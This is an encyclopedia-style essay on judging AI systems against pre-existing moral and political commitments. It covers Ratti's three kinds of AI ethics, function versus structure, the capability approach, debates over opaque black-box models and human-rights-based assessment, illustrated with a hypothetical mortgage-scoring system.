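# Assessing what AI systems do against existing moral and political commitments

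## What it means to judge an AI system from outside

AI ethics is the study of the moral questions that artificial intelligence raises, though the philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists who contribute to it often mean different things by the term. In external assessment, one approach to AI ethics, people compare what an AI system does, and what it is used for, with standards that a society held before the system arrived, such as a right to privacy or a duty not to discriminate. They give little attention to how the system works inside.

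An imaginary bank uses an AI system to score mortgage applicants. The system reads each applicant's file and assigns a risk class, which the bank uses in part to decide whether to lend. A critic can ask whether the refusals, and the practice of deciding loans this way at all, respect commitments that the society already has. An engineer can ask how to build the scorer so that it meets those commitments, which means choosing data and a measure of fairness. A sociologist can ask how the scorer changes lending and borrowing, for instance whether loan officers stop using their own judgement or applicants start arranging their finances to suit the score. These three people are working on different problems and need not disagree.

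Emanuele Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) names each of these inquiries. The critic does "ethics and AI", which assesses a system's functional characteristics (what it does and what it is for) against "pre-existing normative commitments external to AI systems". The engineer does "ethics in AI", which studies how to construct systems so that "their structural characteristics reflect given ethical and/or political commitments". The sociologist does "ethics of AI", which studies how AI tools and "the communal practices of the contexts in which they are implemented" influence each other. A communal practice is a shared activity with its own standards, such as medicine or science. Ratti uses "ethics of AI" much more narrowly than the many people who use it for the whole field.

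The text is a preprint. Ratti posted the first version in March 2025 and the current one that August. In October 2026, the recent publications on the University of Bristol's *Dr Emanuele Ratti* page did not include a journal version. The paper only classifies the three kinds and does not rank them. Ratti objects only to critics who judge one kind by the goals of another, as when they fault general moral principles for giving engineers no instructions. Ratti has no settled answer on how the kinds fit together, but leans towards a division of labour in which people doing ethics and AI work out the commitments and people doing ethics in AI build them into systems.

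That division would match the skills each job requires. Ratti borrows a distinction from the sociologists of science Evans and Collins, between knowing a field well enough to contribute to it and knowing it well enough to talk usefully with those who do. An external assessor must be able to contribute to law, moral philosophy or political theory, but needs only a basic conversational knowledge of AI. Ethics in AI requires roughly the reverse, plus some knowledge of management, because so much of that work happens inside companies.

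### Function and structure

The taxonomy depends on separating what a system does from how it is made. Ratti takes this distinction from Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology at Delft, who argued in *Technological Explanations* (1998) that a technological object has a dual nature. A screwdriver is a physical object, which a physicist could describe completely without mentioning screws. It is also a tool for tightening and loosening screws, and describing it that way requires mentioning people and their purposes. Kroes observed that a purely functional description has "a black box character". On such a description, a television set is anything that produces moving pictures, whatever is inside it.

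Neither description determines the other, because different designs can satisfy the same requirements and one structure can serve several functions. Engineers reason from function to structure when they design a machine, and archaeologists reason from structure to function when they work out what a shaped stone was for, but Kroes denied that either step is a logical deduction. Suppose a rival sorts every applicant exactly as the bank does, but uses a short table of points instead of a large neural network. The two systems have the same functional description, so an external assessor who objects to the bank's refusals must also object to the rival's.

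Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, turned the idea into a research programme, on the premise that an account of an artefact needs both descriptions. They also pointed out that an artefact can be evaluated by how well it performs its function. It is easy to mistake this judgement of performance for a moral one. A scorer that predicts defaults very accurately is a good scorer, but it may still treat some applicants in ways the law forbids.

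Hansson (2002) reports in *Understanding Technological Function* that the philosopher Carl Mitcham asked why artefacts should have a dual nature and not a multiple one, since they can be described physically, chemically, dynamically and so on. Kroes and Meijers replied that the main divide is between properties that involve human intentions and properties that do not. Software is hard to place on either side of that divide. Kroes and Meijers noted that computer programs share some features with machines and others with social creations such as codes of law.

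Ratti, who calls this borrowing "crude", draws the line somewhat differently. Ratti counts the procedures that builders followed and the standards they worked to among an AI system's structural characteristics, and these are full of human intentions. The boundary therefore separates what belongs to the making of the system from what the finished system does in the world, rather than the physical from the intended. The scheme also mostly leaves out hardware.

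The remaining structural element is machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Ratti, drawing on earlier work with Termine and Facchini, divides a machine-learning system into three parts. The training sample is the data from which the system learns. The training engine is the computational procedure that does the learning. The learned model is the result, and it handles new cases.

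The functional side covers tasks and goals. A task is the bare output, such as a classification, a prediction, or a piece of text. A goal is the effect in the world that the output serves. In another of Ratti's examples, a system generates text (the task), which a student then uses for an essay (the goal). The table sorts some plausible features of the mortgage scorer in this way.

| Characteristic | Side | In the mortgage system |
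|---|---|---|
| Task | Functional | Putting an applicant's file in a risk class |
| Goal | Functional | Deciding who gets a mortgage |
| Training sample | Structural | Records of past loans, showing which borrowers repaid |
| Training engine | Structural | The procedure that adjusts the model until its predictions fit those records |
| Learned model | Structural | The model that turns a new file into a risk class |
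| Procedures and standards | Structural | The builders' rules for handling missing entries and for testing accuracy |

Goals lie outside the machine-learning system. The bank could use the same risk classes to decide which customers receive advertisements without changing any code. The same is true of older machines. Kroes's main example is the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that pumped water. Mine owners used it for drainage, but eighteenth-century engineers also used such engines to blow air into furnaces, by pumping water up to a reservoir from which it ran down over a water wheel. The engine's task was the same in both settings, but the goals had little in common.

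An external assessor can therefore object to a system's goal or to its output. Some goals are unacceptable however good the output is, and Ratti cites the uses that the European Union's AI Act prohibits. In other cases the goal is respectable but the output is at fault, and Ratti's example is a mortgage system that excludes people on unlawful grounds. The wrong in that example seems to depend on the output and the goal together, because a risk class excludes nobody until a bank acts on it. Ratti grants that the distinction could be more precise and leaves that work for another paper.

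An external assessor can still take account of some facts about a system's internals. Many external assessments start from the fact that machine-learning systems are opaque or that their data carry bias. Ratti calls these properties "macroproperties", and the assessor accepts them as broad facts without going into the engineering. For example, it matters a great deal to the assessor that a bank cannot tell an applicant why it refused her, but the assessor leaves it to others to work out which features of the network make the decision so hard to explain. Ratti calls this deliberate inattention "black-boxing".

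### Where the ready-made concepts come from

Ratti models ethics and AI on an earlier approach to technology in general, which David Kaplan, the editor of a 2009 anthology in the philosophy of technology, called "philosophy and technology". Kaplan wrote that its aim is to "analyze technology in terms of ready-made philosophical concepts". He had in mind moral and political concepts such as freedom and the general welfare.

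The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* places Kaplan's anthology in a longer tradition, which Mitcham named "humanities philosophy of technology" in a 1994 book. He chose the name because its members accept "the primacy of the humanities over technologies", meaning that human goals and values come first and technology grows out of them. According to the encyclopedia, the tradition's founders tended to treat technology as a single black box. Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse asked how it affected human freedom, and Hans Jonas asked how it related to morality. Most writers in this tradition had little first-hand knowledge of engineering, and almost all viewed technology's effects negatively.

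Since the 1960s a rival school, analytic philosophy of technology, has studied engineering in detail. The dual-nature programme belongs to that school. Ratti's account of external assessment therefore takes its vocabulary from philosophers who wanted to examine the inner workings of technology, but its working habit from philosophers who treated technology as a black box. One can use the vocabulary without adopting the habit. Kroes himself later argued, in *Technical Artefacts*, that artefacts have "inherent moral significance" because of their dual nature, which suggests that not all the moral questions lie outside them.

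External assessment is also narrower in scope than the earlier critiques it grew out of. Ellul judged technology as such, whereas an assessor of the mortgage scorer judges one system with a known task and goal, and may well find it acceptable.

### One moral framework, three uses

A moral theory can be used in more than one of the three kinds of AI ethics. Ratti makes the point with the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed to compare how well people's lives go.

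The capability approach starts from functionings, the things a person may value doing or being, from having enough to eat to taking part in a strike. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, repeat a standard example to show why counting functionings is not enough. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving have the same functioning, since neither is eating, but the person who is fasting could eat. That real freedom to achieve a functioning is a capability, and Sen and Nussbaum want governments to look at capabilities. Nussbaum lists ten central ones and holds that every citizen should have each at least to some threshold level.

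Whether a resource gives someone a capability depends on conversion factors. These may be personal (a working pair of legs, the ability to read), social (norms about what women may do) or environmental (climate, terrain). A bicycle greatly extends what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does little for the same person in a desert. Ratti and Graves place mortgage decisions under the capability that Nussbaum calls control over one's environment. A loan can extend that control, given the right conversion factors.

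Ratti illustrates ethics and AI with the United Nations System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019), a plan to help countries, especially poorer ones, build their capacity in AI. Its standards, human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, predate the technology. Programmes under the plan should respect human rights and "balance economic, social and environmental goals". The work has four layers: infrastructure; data; human capital and social capabilities; and policy, law and human rights. Agencies must also check that AI is the appropriate tool and consider alternatives, a question anyone can raise without examining a system's inner workings. Ratti connects the plan to the capability approach through the UN's long-standing interest in human development.

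The example fits, with two reservations. First, the road map's principles govern the UN's own programmes, so Ratti stretches them by presenting them as a test for any system someone wishes to develop. Second, and more seriously, the board warned that existing laws, policies and human rights standards might prove inadequate for what AI would soon bring, and that new normative standards might be necessary. If so, existing commitments alone may not be enough to assess an AI system.

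For ethics in AI the example is a mathematical model. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe a person's situation with a handful of quantities. Let *x* stand for the resources the person can reach, including money, information and any AI product on sale. Let *c* stand for personal characteristics, such as eyesight or literacy, and *s* for social conditions, such as roads, libraries and prevailing norms. The person chooses a way of using the resources, *f*, and ends up with a bundle of functionings *b*:

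*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

At the moment of choice, people can vary *x* and *f* but not *c* or *s*. The set *Q* of all bundles a person could reach this way is that person's freedom. *Q*\*, which London and Heidari call real freedom, consists of the bundles in *Q* that keep the person at or above a basic minimum in health, bodily integrity and every other central capability.

They then give two conditions that any permissible interaction with a person must meet. An interaction here is anything another agent or an AI system does that alters the person's resources, characteristics or social conditions. The first condition is that it must not empty *Q*\*: someone who could live above the minimum beforehand must still be able to afterwards. The second protects people's own plans. Let *v* rate each bundle on every one of the person's considered goals separately, with no attempt to add the ratings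 up. One bundle beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The set *M*(*Q*, *v*) contains the bundles that nothing else in *Q* beats, in other words the best lives open to this person by the person's own lights. If *Q*′ is the person's freedom after the interaction, the condition is:

for every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*) there is some *b*′ in *Q*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*)

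So an interaction may remove options if, for each of the best options the person had, it leaves one that is at least as good on every goal.

London and Heidari do not discuss mortgages, but their conditions can be applied to them. A refused applicant who can go on renting a decent home still has a non-empty *Q*\*. Whether the refusal meets the second condition depends on the options she had before the bank brought in the scorer. If she could have had the loan then, and owning a house was central to the life she wanted, the refusal may leave her with nothing as good, in which case the condition fails. If no lender would have accepted her anyway, the refusal removes nothing from *Q* and the condition holds. Discrimination would put the first condition back in question, because London and Heidari, following Nussbaum, hold that the basic minimum requires treatment as a moral equal.

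An interaction that meets both conditions can be permissible, but it does not necessarily provide a meaningful benefit. A voice-controlled speaker that saves its owner from reaching for a phone benefits them only in a weak sense. For a benefit to be meaningful, London and Heidari require that the system improve either the person's basic capabilities or the best lives open to that person.

Ratti counts this as ethics in AI because the model specifies the structure a truly assistive system must have. That seems only half right. The model's terms describe a person and a society. None of them represents a training sample or a learned model, and an AI system enters only as one of the resources in *x* or as a cause of changes in *x*, *c* or *s*. London and Heidari add in a footnote that they do not currently intend anyone to implement the model in code, and that they foresee ethical and technical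 problems for anyone who tried. They hope to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary from the start of a project. That would help with design, so the label partly fits, but a regulator could also apply the same two conditions to a finished product from outside.

Ratti places the joint paper with Mark Graves in the ethics of AI. The paper's central case is a health-risk algorithm, widely used in the United States, that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick. It used spending on health care as a stand-in for medical need, but spending tracks need only among people who can get care, which in America depends on things like insurance, a steady job and where one lives. Ratti and Graves treat access to care as a conversion factor that the builders assumed everyone had. A study of the algorithm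 alone could easily have missed the fault, because it came from a poor fit between the algorithm and the lives of the people it scored. A mortgage scorer could go wrong in the same way if it treated a thin credit file as a sign of risk in a town where many careful people have never had a bank account.

Ratti and Graves draw two questions from this case that apply to any AI tool. The first, which conversion factors people must have to benefit from the tool, is a matter for philosophy and sociology. The second, how the designers accounted for those factors, calls for what they describe as a technical investigation. They work through it for a tool that picks diabetic patients to receive healthy meals at home, examining which records the builders used, how they handled missing data, and whether they assumed that every patient owns a freezer and a microwave. At that point, the study of a tool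 in its setting has become advice on how to build it, which is ethics in AI. A bank's auditors who followed the same procedure would have to read the scorer's technical documentation closely, while an external assessor could skip most of it.

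## The case for leaving the inner workings closed

An external assessor who leaves most of the mortgage scorer's technical documentation unread could give three reasons, which differ a great deal in strength. "Treat it as a black box" can mean any of them. She could say that the inner workings are someone else's job and that she can answer her own question without them. This is a choice of method, which she can reverse whenever a case calls for it. She could say that nobody can know the inner workings, so reading on would waste her time. This is a claim about evidence, and better tools could overturn it. Or she could say that the inner workings make no moral difference, because what counts is how the bank treats people. This is a moral claim, and if it is true, it holds even for a system whose every step is public.

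Ratti needs only the choice of method, not the claim about knowledge. That claim is what people most often mean when they call AI a black box, and it is vaguer than it looks. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) uses Jenna Burrell's list of three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy among the people looking, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. Only the third limits what an expert with full access could find out. A bank, for example, may keep a scorer secret even if it is simple enough to fit on a single page.

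Complexity also hides only part of a system's structure. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* repeats Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Under training opacity, experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Under inference opacity, they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a given input. Both are common in large neural networks, but neither stops anyone from reading the bank's past loan records or the model builders' rules for missing entries, which are also structural characteristics.

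### Old standards for new conduct

The most general argument for external assessment starts from the premise that moral standards govern human conduct, whatever means people use. Building an AI system is conduct, and so is using one to score loan applicants. The standards that already govern lending therefore still apply when a lender uses an AI system, and no new ones are needed.

Ratti takes the premise from Tom Beauchamp, who wrote a standard textbook of biomedical ethics with James Childress. They derive their four principles (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) from what they call the common morality, which applies to everyone everywhere. In Beauchamp's words, "all human conduct is rightly judged by its standards". Ratti argues that even explainability, the demand that people be able to get an explanation of what a system does, reduces to older principles such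 as justice and respect for autonomy, together with the importance of trust, although no older code of ethics contains it.

In *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics*, Sætra and Danaher (2022) reach a similar view by a different argument. They see no need for separate computer, data, robot and AI ethics, because established and more general branches of ethics often cover the same ground. They also think multiplying the fields does harm, because the boundaries between them are unclear, people repeat work already done in other fields, and some overlook more basic ethical insights. Other philosophers have replied that unclear boundaries are a problem for a few neighbouring fields, not for specialisation in general.

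The argument doesn't require a single morality that binds everyone, which many philosophers doubt exists. It requires only that a society's own commitments bind the people who act within it. But it establishes only which standards apply, not what evidence is needed to apply them. The law of murder covers poisoning as well as stabbing, but a court trying a poisoner still calls a toxicologist. Similarly, an old duty not to discriminate covers the bank's scorer, but finding out whether the bank has broken it may require examining the scorer's inner workings. The argument therefore supports judging AI by existing standards, but it isn't by itself a reason to leave anything closed.

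### Effects that many designs can share

A better reason to set aside the network's inner workings is that a refused applicant experiences only the bank's decision and its consequences. The bank could also have produced the same refusals with a different design, such as the short table of points that its imaginary rival uses. A rule about refusals would cover both lenders and would still apply if they changed methods, unlike a rule about neural networks.

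Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral when it specifies a result and leaves the means open. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 illustrates this in its article on freedom of expression, which Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) quote in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*. The article protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas", which covers a post on a social network without amendment. But it also allows states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". That list names the mass media of 1950, and deciding whether it covers a streaming service would require legal interpretation.

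The merits of neutral wording are disputed because it has drawbacks. More general rules give less guidance, so courts and regulators have to supply the detail later. Drafters can also build a technology into a rule without naming it. A ban on rejecting loan applicants because of their ethnicity looks neutral, but its drafter probably pictured a loan officer with motives. It is hard to say what "because of" means when a model has found a pattern in postcodes. The UN board whose road map Ratti uses as an example had a similar concern when it warned that existing standards might prove inadequate.

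The moral premise, that only outputs and purposes affect people, is also open to challenge. It implies that two systems with the same outputs and purposes are morally alike, whatever happens inside them. But some people think that we owe those we judge a certain kind of attention as well as a correct result. Ratti cites work by Grant, Behrends and Basl on "duties of consideration", which automated decisions may violate. On that view, a loan applicant could have a complaint about how the bank reached its decision even if a conscientious loan officer would also have turned her down. An assessor can avoid this dispute by claiming only that it makes sense to start with outputs and purposes, because most of the harm shows up there.

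### Purposes that no engineering can redeem

Live facial recognition identifies people in a crowd as they pass a camera. One objection is that it misidentifies some of them, which better engineering might fix. Another is that it lets the authorities learn who went to a demonstration, and improving the system makes this problem worse. Amnesty International lists privacy, non-discrimination, assembly and association among the rights the technology threatens. Someone who objects to the system's purpose does not need to know how it works, because nothing about how it is built would change her mind.

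Ratti gives face recognition as an example of what the European Union's AI Act prohibits, which is imprecise because the Act bans only some uses of it. But this detail fits the argument, since the same task can be lawful or unlawful depending on what someone does with it, and no one can tell which from the software alone.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on health records to predict which patients would die within three to twelve months, as an aid to palliative care. Suppose a hospital considers giving such predictions to the patients themselves. It must decide whether dying people should receive this information, given how it may affect the time they have left. A perfect account of how the network made its predictions would not help with that decision.

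The strong claim, that a system's inner workings do not matter morally, holds when its purpose is unacceptable. But this covers only a small share of cases. Most systems serve purposes that few people object to in principle, such as deciding who gets a mortgage. A large middle group of purposes is acceptable only if the system is good enough. Many people would let software read X-rays if it missed few tumours and would forbid it if it missed many, so their verdict on the purpose depends on how well the system performs. An assessor who extends the argument to this group assumes that verdict without knowing the system's performance.

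### Who writes the standards

The case for outside standards is partly political. Nobody should write the rules by which others will judge them, but technology companies have written many such rules. Yeung and colleagues describe a wave of ethical codes that firms and industry bodies published after public opinion turned against them. The codes share some terms, such as fairness and transparency, but "AI ethics" has no fixed content, which makes it "an empty vessel" that people can fill as they like. Most codes contain little guidance on what to do when two principles conflict and almost no discussion of enforcement. Critics call this ethics washing, which means adopting the language of ethics to look responsible and keep binding law away while changing little.

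Amnesty International gives an insider's account of how firms react to standards they did not write. In 2018 it launched the Toronto Declaration with the campaign group Access Now, to spell out what existing human rights law requires of machine learning. Some company representatives joined the one-day drafting session and influenced the wording, but even they avoided endorsing the declaration in public. One objection Amnesty heard was that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable". Google published its own principles a few weeks later. In Amnesty's view, these did not stop Project Dragonfly, a search engine that would have complied with Chinese censorship, and protests by employees and human rights groups seem to have done more.

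Yeung and colleagues want to replace such codes with international human rights, which companies did not write and cannot amend. These rights belong to a particular vision of political life, constitutional democracy, whereas most codes list principles "effectively plucked out of the air". The rights also come with courts, monitoring bodies and a settled method, described in the next section, for resolving conflicts between them.

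These arguments are persuasive about who should write the standards, but they don't show that outsiders should examine AI systems only from the outside. A tax inspector applies a law that the taxpayer did not write, and still reads the taxpayer's books. Yeung and colleagues want human rights to govern design as well, and propose adapting engineers' safety techniques so that systems also comply with rights. Amnesty International likewise asks companies to consider rights from the start of a product's life. Leaving the inner workings closed may even suit companies, some of which would welcome an assessor who never asks for documents.

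A standard written by outsiders, including academics, can also lack force. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* attributes the weakness of ethics against ethics washing partly to a style of philosophy in which people define good principles first and hope that good practice will follow.

### Dividing the labour

Ratti prefers a practical defence. Evans and Collins distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to add to a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to work successfully with those who do. Many philosophers of biology have interactional expertise in biology. They could not run an experiment, but biologists find them worth talking to. The three kinds of AI ethics need different mixtures of the two kinds of expertise.

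| Kind of AI ethics | Contributory expertise | Interactional expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and AI (external assessment) | Law, moral and political philosophy, political theory | AI, at a basic level |
| Ethics in AI | AI, organisation and management science | Ethics and political philosophy |
| Ethics of AI | Applied ethics, philosophy of technology, social sciences | AI, at a more advanced level |

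Hardly anyone could fill every cell. If each group does what it is trained for and can talk to the others, a lawyer may leave the scorer's inner workings to specialists, as an architect does with the chemistry of cement.

This also gives Ratti an answer to the complaint that ethical principles are useless to engineers. Luke Munn calls them "highly abstract and ambiguous". Ratti replies that Munn expects principles to work as rules. People follow rules, but they weigh principles against each other, and a community then turns the result into standards for particular cases, much as legislatures and courts do with a constitution. The precedent is the 1978 Belmont Report, whose three principles for research on human subjects were general enough for people to accept while disagreeing about specific applications.

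This approach is weakest at the step from a moral or political commitment to a measure of whether a system meets it. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, of racial discrimination, and the tool's maker, Northpointe, denied the charge. As Ratti recounts, they were using different measures. Northpointe relied on calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica relied on predictive equality, which requires defendants who do not go on to reoffend to face the same risk of a wrongly high score whatever their race. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both.

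Choosing between these measures is a moral decision, and Ratti would leave it to people who work on ethics and AI. But they must first understand both measures and why they conflict. That takes more statistics than "a basic level" suggests, though far less than building the tool would. If the assessor says only that "the system must not discriminate", an engineer will choose the measure, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

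The division of labor also assumes that someone will do the other part of the work. Engineers in a company have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that may reduce profits. Ratti cites Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a leading member of its Ethical AI team, as an example of how that can end. So the argument justifies one person with one job in setting the inner workings aside, but not an assessment in which nobody examines them.

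### Relying on systems that nobody can explain

None of these arguments depends on a system's inner workings being unknowable. But many modern systems are opaque in practice, which raises the question of whether anyone should use them. Several philosophers think people can use such systems responsibly, based mostly on examples from medicine.

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues, following London, who co-wrote the capability model described earlier, say that trust in such drugs rests on clinical trials and on the institutions that run and check them. Doctors have also trusted explanations too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. If tested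 results can be better supported than the theories meant to explain them, refusing an accurate system because it is opaque may lead to avoidable deaths, and some authors have called this refusal a "lethal prejudice".

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2024) defends the preference for interpretable systems. It argues that clinicians may favour a system they can interpret over a more accurate one they cannot, and that this alone gives designers a reason to care about interpretability. That seems right, since an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. But this reason is about getting people to use AI, and it would no longer apply if clinicians became willing to use systems they can't interpret.

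Durán and Jongsma offer the most developed account of when to trust a black box. They call it computational reliabilism, and it comes from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. Let *T* mean that a system's next set of results is trustworthy. Let *R* mean that a reliable process is producing the results, and *L* that an unreliable process has been right so far by luck. Then:

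Pr(*T* | *R*) > Pr(*T* | *L*)

A good record justifies trust only if there is reason to think that the process behind it is reliable. In one imaginary case, a system calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff may trust a dose they cannot derive themselves, provided they have grounds for believing that the system usually gets doses right.

Four kinds of evidence can supply those grounds. Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They check its robustness, meaning whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model. They review past successes and failures in designing and running similar systems. They also consult experts, whose judgement carries special weight in medicine. Some of this evidence comes from inside. How a team designed and coded its system is a fact about procedures and standards, which Ratti counts as structural. Under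 computational reliabilism, a doctor doesn't need an explanation of each result, but somebody must still examine how the builders worked.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools would not remove the problem. To make an opaque algorithm *A* transparent, engineers build a second program *P* that displays what *A* is supposedly doing. Users then need a reason to believe that *P* represents *A* faithfully, and *P* may be just as opaque. Babic and colleagues criticize LIME, a popular tool of this kind, on related grounds. If a lender's model refuses an applicant called Steve, LIME builds a simple linear model that would also have refused him and reports which factors mattered in that simple model. It would build a different one for another applicant, because a linear model can approximate the lender's model near a single case but not across all cases. Steve may therefore receive an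 explanation about his income that does not describe how the lender's model works.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) replies to Durán and Jongsma with several objections. One is that Durán and Jongsma say their account does not require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Another is that a model trained on old data may stop working as well as it did, whereas paracetamol works the same way every year. For example, an algorithm that diagnoses the severity of cancer might learn, correctly, that patients in one postcode near a toxic factory tend to have serious disease. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overrate the severity of disease in people from that postcode, and some of them may have surgery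 they do not need.

Their objection about hidden values is more fundamental. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain an extra month of life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can question assumptions they cannot see. Durán and Jongsma partly anticipated this. They blame the threat to patients' autonomy on the lack of choice, and want systems to offer several treatments with their risks. That would help, but any ranking of the treatments could depend on the same hidden assumptions.

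The two sides are closer on the moral question than the titles of their papers suggest. Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result settles what to do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who trust the prediction completely can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others, also for safety, would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

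Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a single "black box problem". The word "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and people often want it only as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Making it the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem. The bank's critics, for example, should ask for evidence that it treats ethnic groups fairly, and comparing refusals might provide that evidence without interpreting the model. This argument is probably the best philosophical support for external assessment, because it directs attention back to the commitment being assessed. It doesn't rule out cases where looking inside is the only means that works.

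Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a reliable model they do not understand, as long as there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. To show that understanding is not enough for trust, they imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned of this rule would trust the algorithm less. But the example also seems to support looking inside, because if the algorithm had been opaque, people would have discovered the rule only if someone had thought to test for red sports cars.

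Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, asks which decisions an opaque system may make, rather than how to make it explainable. The idea comes from robotics, where an envelope is the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher works because engineers built a closed box around a simple machine. A humanoid robot washing dishes in a kitchen would have to tell a plate from a tablet computer, and might scrub a non-stick pan with a wire brush. Robbins proposes that people accept opaque AI when they have similarly confined it to tasks and settings where it cannot do serious harm.

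Drawing an envelope requires knowing five things about a system: its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. All five are easy to state for software that classifies moles as malignant or harmless, so Robbins sees no need for an explanation of each result, provided the software outperforms dermatologists. They are harder to state for a voice assistant. In 2018 an Amazon Echo mistook a couple's private conversation for a series of commands, recorded it and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple could not have said what counted as an input or what the device's boundaries were. Some envelopes may also place too great a burden on people. Driverless cars would be safest on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, but the people who now walk and cycle there would lose the use of those roads.

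Envelopment still requires knowledge of a system's training data, because those data are part of the envelope. Robbins accepts opaque systems in cancer diagnosis, but he does not think they should decide mortgage applications. Refusing someone a loan without an explanation is "arbitrary and unacceptable", he argues, because the refusal can do real damage to a person's life. A later section discusses whether applicants have a right to an explanation.

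### Opacity and bias are facts about the inside

External assessors often criticize opaque models and biased data, which are both facts about structure. Ratti answers that assessors use these facts only as broad macroproperties. An assessor doesn't need to know what makes a network hard to interpret to argue that people have a right to an explanation and that opaque systems violate it.

The answer is a good one for philosophical work of that general kind, but it is harder to defend when the assessor turns to a particular system. The bank's neural network and its rival's table of points sort every applicant identically, so they have the same functional description. But the network is opaque, and anyone can read the table. If the assessor criticises the bank for opacity but not the rival, she is judging the two systems by their structure, though only in coarse terms. Ratti partly concedes this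 by saying that macroproperties may refer to structural components. It would be more accurate to define external assessment as the study of functional characteristics together with a few coarse facts about structure.

A coarse description can also leave out facts that an assessor needs. "The scorer is opaque" may mean that the bank keeps it secret, that its staff cannot understand it, or that nobody could. Secrecy is the bank's choice, and a regulator could quickly end it. If the cause is complexity, the next question is whether the bank needed such a complex model. Babic and colleagues note that a simple model that performs equally well often seems to exist but can be hard to find, and that sometimes there may be none. The assessor's verdict on the bank could depend on which of these is true, and she cannot tell from the word "opaque" alone.

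"Biased" is harder still, because whether the same data are biased depends on the goal. In a well-known case from medicine, Rich Caruana and colleagues worked on predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had survived because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network was right about deaths under the hospitals' usual practice, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people.

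An external assessor is well placed to see that, since goals are her subject. But she could not have guessed that the records left out the treatment these patients received. Someone who knew how the data were produced would have had to tell her. She would need similar help with the mortgage scorer, whose training records show who repaid past loans but may contain nothing about the people whom loan officers turned away. She does not need to examine the parameters, but if she treats "the data may be biased" as a stock warning about all machine learning, she cannot tell whether it applies to this bank.

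## How an AI system is assessed against fundamental rights

To decide whether the bank may use its scorer, an assessor needs a standard as well as knowledge of what the scorer does and where its data came from. Many people who judge AI from outside choose fundamental rights, which are protections such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing that constitutions, charters and treaties guarantee. Treaties usually call them human rights. They come with a procedure for deciding hard cases, and an outsider can carry out all but one step, which requires someone who knows how to build such systems.

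### Why assessors choose rights

Human rights have legal force, which companies' own ethics codes lack. Jones (2023) points out in *AI governance and human rights*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that people in many parts of the world can go to court and win a binding order when their government has violated their rights, and that UN bodies and other states can add pressure. Governments and companies already have human rights commitments, so their AI systems will face this scrutiny even if nobody considered rights when designing them.

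Rights also have unusually wide support. Every state has joined at least some of the core human rights treaties. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) points out that most research on fairness in AI comes from Western institutions, but the systems it shapes are used all over the world and carry the researchers' local values with them. Human rights could serve as a basis that people in other traditions recognise, and the paper cites scholarship that finds some support for them in African, Islamic and Confucian thought as well as Western. Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights* (2025) reports that 21 countries backed a joint statement that year that based AI governance on international human rights law. However, a government can easily sign such a text and ignore it at home.

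Rights also have the less obvious advantage of directing attention to people. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software, which found that the papers contained little about why the bias was harmful, or to whom. An assessor who starts from rights has to name the people harmed and what they lost. In the bank's case, the assessor would point to a family that did not get a mortgage rather than to a skewed distribution of scores.

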